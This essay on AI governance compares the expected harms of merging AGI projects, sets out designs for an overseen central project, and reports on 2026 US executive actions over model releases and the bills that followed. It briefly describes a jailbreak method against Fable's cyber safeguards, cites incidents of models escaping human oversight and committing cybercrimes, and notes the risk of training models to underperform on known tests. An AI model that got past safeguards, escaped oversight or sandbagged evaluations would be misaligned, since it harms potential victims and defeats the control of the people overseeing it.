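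A merger would concentrate power partly by leaving everyone else with weaker AI, because a sole project has less reason to sell its best systems. The project would also be closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to several.

The effect on security is less clear. A large enough project could have more employees and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller ones, which would offset the advantage of having fewer systems to defend. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to protect better against ordinary thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal from a national project.

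They tentatively oppose centralizing, mainly because it concentrates power. The leaders of a sole project could drop a written safeguard more easily than they could remove a rival. The difference is smaller if a government is in control, because it might order the rivals to merge or close. But such an order would be public and the companies could fight it in court, whereas officials might quietly ignore an internal rule.

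They list several ways they could be wrong. Good security may be possible for one project but not for several, and regulation may fail to restrain the race between Western companies. China may lack the chips to speed up in response to a merger. Someone may find a way to make a central project's safeguards hold. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher.

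### Comparing the expected harms

That last estimate may matter more than all the others. Let C be the harm from a catastrophe and T the harm from a lasting tyranny, measured on the same scale. Centralizing is worth it only if

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × C > (rise in the probability of tyranny) × T

Suppose that with several projects there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 4% chance of tyranny, and that a merger would change these to 7% and 8%. Count a catastrophe as 100 units of harm and a tyranny as 60. The merger then prevents 3 units of expected harm and adds 2.4, so it is narrowly worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative, and modest changes to them reverse the answer:

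| Assumption | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm added | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| China speeds up, so the risk of catastrophe falls only to 8% | 2.0 | 2.4 | No |
| Safeguards are weaker, so the risk of tyranny rises to 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 | No |
| A tyranny counts as 80 units | 3.0 | 3.2 | No |
| The risk of catastrophe falls only to 8%, but better safeguards hold the risk of tyranny to 7% | 2.0 | 1.8 | Yes |

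Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a percentage point or two, so the comparison gives someone whose estimates are close to these little reason for confidence either way. But people with very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe can reasonably reach firm and opposite conclusions. In the starting case, the merger removes 30% of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the same proportional cut prevents 15 units of expected harm, which outweighs any increase in the risk of tyranny below 25 percentage points. For someone who puts it at 5%, the cut prevents only 1.5 units, and the merger is a mistake.

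Aschenbrenner would dispute a different input, because he thinks chief executives with superintelligence would be more dangerous than a government with it. If he is right, the merger also lowers the risk of tyranny, and there is no trade-off to calculate. His case therefore depends heavily on whether the old restraints on government would survive automation.

### Designs for a checked central project

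Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of a central project matters more than the number of projects. One design would limit the project to safety testing and pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Western developers would no longer race to train ever-larger models, and customers could still choose among sellers.

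But the project could use each new model before anyone else had a comparable one. Outsiders would have to detect and stop this, and Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan for a central project that looks robust enough.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes more detailed internal controls. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over training and internal use. The proposal is based partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members are confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy may reject that board's advice, whereas the AGI project would have to follow its board's decisions. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each AI model before it was trained, used internally, or given access to more systems.

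Technical staff could halt a training run on their own authority, as Toyota workers can stop a production line, though a longer pause would need their superiors' approval. They could also dissent anonymously through a representative. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that automation threatens this oversight. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it, so she proposes a hard limit on the speed-up. Such a limit would also keep more people in positions where they could refuse an order, but it would be very unpopular with leaders who believed that China was catching up.

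These are mainly checks against accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic uses to the government, so that the board doesn't become too powerful. The board could therefore block an unreliable model but might have to approve a reliable one that the president wanted to use to spy on opponents. She treats the wider problem of concentrated power as outside her scope, except for how to respond to a coup by people inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But if the president led the coup, the military might support it.

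A multilateral project addresses that case more directly, since the other governments could resist a member that turned authoritarian. Forethought favors a coalition of democracies over a worldwide body, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a worldwide one. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries didn't dominate. Letting the shares change with population would be risky because a country might one day multiply its citizens very quickly, perhaps by creating digital ones. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would then negotiate a new one. Forethought considers these features desirable if the first AGI project might grow into a world government, but doesn't claim they are best overall.

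The allies' votes would mean little if all the data centers were on American soil, as Aschenbrenner wants, and American officials could keep running the models after losing a vote. The allies would need some physical control, such as a share of the hardware or the ability to withhold parts for new chips. But a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain. Forethought notes that other countries could seek access to the model weights by threatening a single government with war or a cutoff of chipmaking components, and that these threats would work less well against a coalition.

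## The US government's control over model releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government left the AI companies separate but gained a say in when they could release their best models. Congress had not voted for this form of central permission.

The push for government control began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a breakthrough ability to find and exploit flaws in software. As Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat recounts in Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), President Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump pulled a draft order hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. On June 2 he signed a milder one, which cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30.

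### A voluntary framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order also creates a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

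Participation is voluntary. In section 3(c) Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, gives no one a right to enforce the order against the government in court.

### The June 12 letter

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it switched both models off for everyone.

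The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, but never to cut off every foreigner from a product.

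The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so the best account of the safety concern comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

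There are other accounts of what prompted the letter. The Council on Foreign Relations notes a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both models became available again on July 1, after 19 days.

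OpenAI was more accommodating and, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

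### The safety case

The government had a reasonable case for early access, because a model that can find flaws in software helps both the defenders who patch them and the attackers who exploit them. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need 45 days to fix what a new model can find, and attackers need 5 days after its release to start using it. If both groups get the model on the same day, the software is exposed for 40 days. A 30-day head start for defenders cuts this to 10 days, and the 90 days in the May draft would have eliminated it. The head start loses its value if another developer releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

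Cybersecurity also allows a regulator to set a fairly objective threshold. Rosenblat points out that a model either exploits a given vulnerability or does not, whereas experts disagree about how to test whether it could help build a biological weapon. Rosenblat objects that the order is too weak, because a voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer or one that stops cooperating.

The June 12 letter is harder to defend, but there are good arguments for the power to act that quickly. Once a jailbreak spreads, attackers can use it immediately, while a hearing might take weeks. Anthropic itself suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Fears of dangerous models also had some basis. In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to impose binding standards, citing incidents that summer in which models had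 escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes.

However, the letter was poorly suited to this danger. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, and the order stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, withdrawing Fable protected hardly anyone. The government has not published the evidence that would show whether Anthropic was right.

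### Licensing in all but name

Adam Conner, a technology policy analyst, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The administration sets the standards, helps decide who gets early access, and influences when the public gets a model. The framework is officially voluntary, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president holding this power alone and in secret. For example, the White House could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats the same status.

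The evidence for an implied threat is suggestive but limited. It is mainly that one company lost its models after reportedly refusing a pause, and that OpenAI accepted a delay two weeks later. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to please the government, such as its contract for classified military work. Still, a company that expects punishment for releasing a model without approval will act as if it needs a license.

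Before the letter arrived, J. Benton Heath had argued in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order continues a style of government based on broad executive discretion. An agency that wants to bind an industry must normally have authority from Congress, publish a draft rule, consider public comments and defend the final rule in court. A voluntary arrangement avoids these steps. Heath thinks the leading companies might accept it because the order never defines "trusted partner" or limits how long partners may keep their privileged access. Without such a limit, a model might never reach the public. Companies on good terms with the White House could also use the system to keep out competitors.

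Heath assumed the scheme would depend on the industry's willing cooperation, since the order invoked no statute. The Commerce Department soon showed that it could use a separate law against a company that did not cooperate. Companies therefore have reason to fear staying out of the framework, in addition to what they gain by joining.

### Who can check the government

**Published rules.** The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It claimed exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release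 Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government did this despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them. But Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists further unanswered questions, including whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. This matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

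The administration has been more open about what it expects of companies. It announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry on September 29. On December 3 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, published deadlines that six companies had accepted: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The pledges also place no limits on the government.

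Anthropic received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the June 12 letter contained no specifics, which made it difficult for the company to fix the problem or dispute it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the letter "standardless". The lack of written reasons also encouraged suspicion of retaliation, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and the company was still fighting that designation in court. Officials may have acted purely for safety, but nobody outside the government could tell.

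**Courts.** The 2018 export law exempts the department's decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but such cases are harder to win, and Anthropic got its models back sooner than a lawsuit would probably have ended. Courts may do more about the secrecy, because the judge in the Protect Democracy case can read the withheld pages privately and order the government to release any that aren't legally exempt from disclosure.

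**Congress.** By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Several senators wrote to the administration asking about the framework. Congress has much stronger tools, such as subpoenas, and its leaders may want to use them once Democrats take control in January 2027. Madison would have considered this partisan motive useful for checking the executive, but it will be weaker whenever one party holds both Congress and the presidency.

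Rival developers can supply evidence, as when Anthropic used GPT-5.5 to argue that its own model posed no special danger, but they have little reason to defend a company whose customers they might win. The secrecy of the review framework also favors large companies over small ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the big developers have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. Competition from Chinese developers also limits American power. War on the Rocks warns that unpredictable pauses will push customers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. American companies would therefore lose business under long or arbitrary bans, but even justified bans would be less effective.

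### Three bills

Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so its complaint was not about the government's power to stop a release. Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of December 4, would provide a statute. Under all three, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organize evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

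| Proposal | Who tests the models | Standard for release | Distinctive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Regulator must approve each advanced model | Licensing before release |
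| SAFE AI Act (draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act changes what happens when officials do nothing. An official can keep a model off the market under a licensing rule by not answering the application, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires the government to act to stop a release, which gives the developer a decision to challenge. Licensing is safer if the main worry is that a dangerous model will be released, but it makes favoritism easier to hide. A deadline for each decision and written reasons for any refusal would help.

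The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally, which addresses the danger that a company secretly uses its best system to gain power. Officials could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban fully automated research. But they might slow one company while sparing a favorite, unless the limits had to apply equally to all. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, while most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

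All three proposals leave the decision to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. Howard Lutnick, who signed the June 12 letter, held that post. Independent testers could embarrass a secretary who ignored their findings, but they could not release a blocked model. Unless the final text said otherwise, a developer could sue under ordinary administrative law, and a court could overturn a decision that was arbitrary or lacked evidence. This would be a considerable improvement on the export law. But judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and winning after a year would do little for a developer if rivals had surpassed its model within months.

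Conner also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has not been able to cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It must pass a law, which the president can veto, so overriding a restriction the president wanted would take two-thirds of both houses. A better design would let the government impose an emergency restriction within hours, but make each one expire after a few weeks unless an independent court extended it.

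### Licensing and free speech

Ben Vagle has proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing of model weights. The Supreme Court has long been suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship, it held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly. Under similar rules, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June 12 letter before a judge within days.

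It is uncertain whether weights count as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a dispute over export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But people can read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean little to a reader. A developer that publishes weights for others to study probably has a better claim to protection than one that sells access to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Fable.

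National security can also outweigh the protection of speech. In 1979 a federal judge blocked Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months, until the government dropped the case because similar information had appeared elsewhere. The government would have a stronger argument for blocking a model that could write working cyberattacks than for blocking one whose political answers it disliked. Conner fears that officials might secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. A statute could forbid such demands without reducing safety, whether or not courts consider model weights to be speech.

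### Public ownership

A separate dispute is over who should own the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in them, and the journalist Spencer Ackerman has called for nationalizing them. On the other side, David Sacks, a key architect of the Trump administration's AI policy, has warned about a "Central Government AI", and the policy analyst Adam Thierer has argued against government control. The dispute does not split neatly along party lines, since Trump has also talked about taking equity stakes.

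Supporters of public ownership argue that a few founders and investors should not control a technology that could replace much of the workforce, or keep most of the profits from it. Profits and control can be separated. If the public received half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would get half the dividends on those shares but only about 25% of the votes, because the founders' single share carries 50.1%. This would spread the wealth without giving the White House control of the models, but it would leave the founders' power almost unchanged, which would disappoint people who want democratic control.

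A government stake with enough votes to control a company raises the problem that worries Sacks. The government would profit from the models it was supposed to block, and it could favor its own companies by delaying a competitor's release. If it held half of every leading company, they would share an owner with little reason to let them expose one another. An independent public fund could hold and vote the shares instead, but its trustees would need protection from dismissal by the president.

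Full nationalization would go further, because it would leave no independent company to oppose the government. Within hours of the June 12 letter, Anthropic told the public what the government had ordered, disputed the evidence and named a rival's model that could do the same thing. The head of a nationalized laboratory who did this would be contradicting their employer and could be fired.
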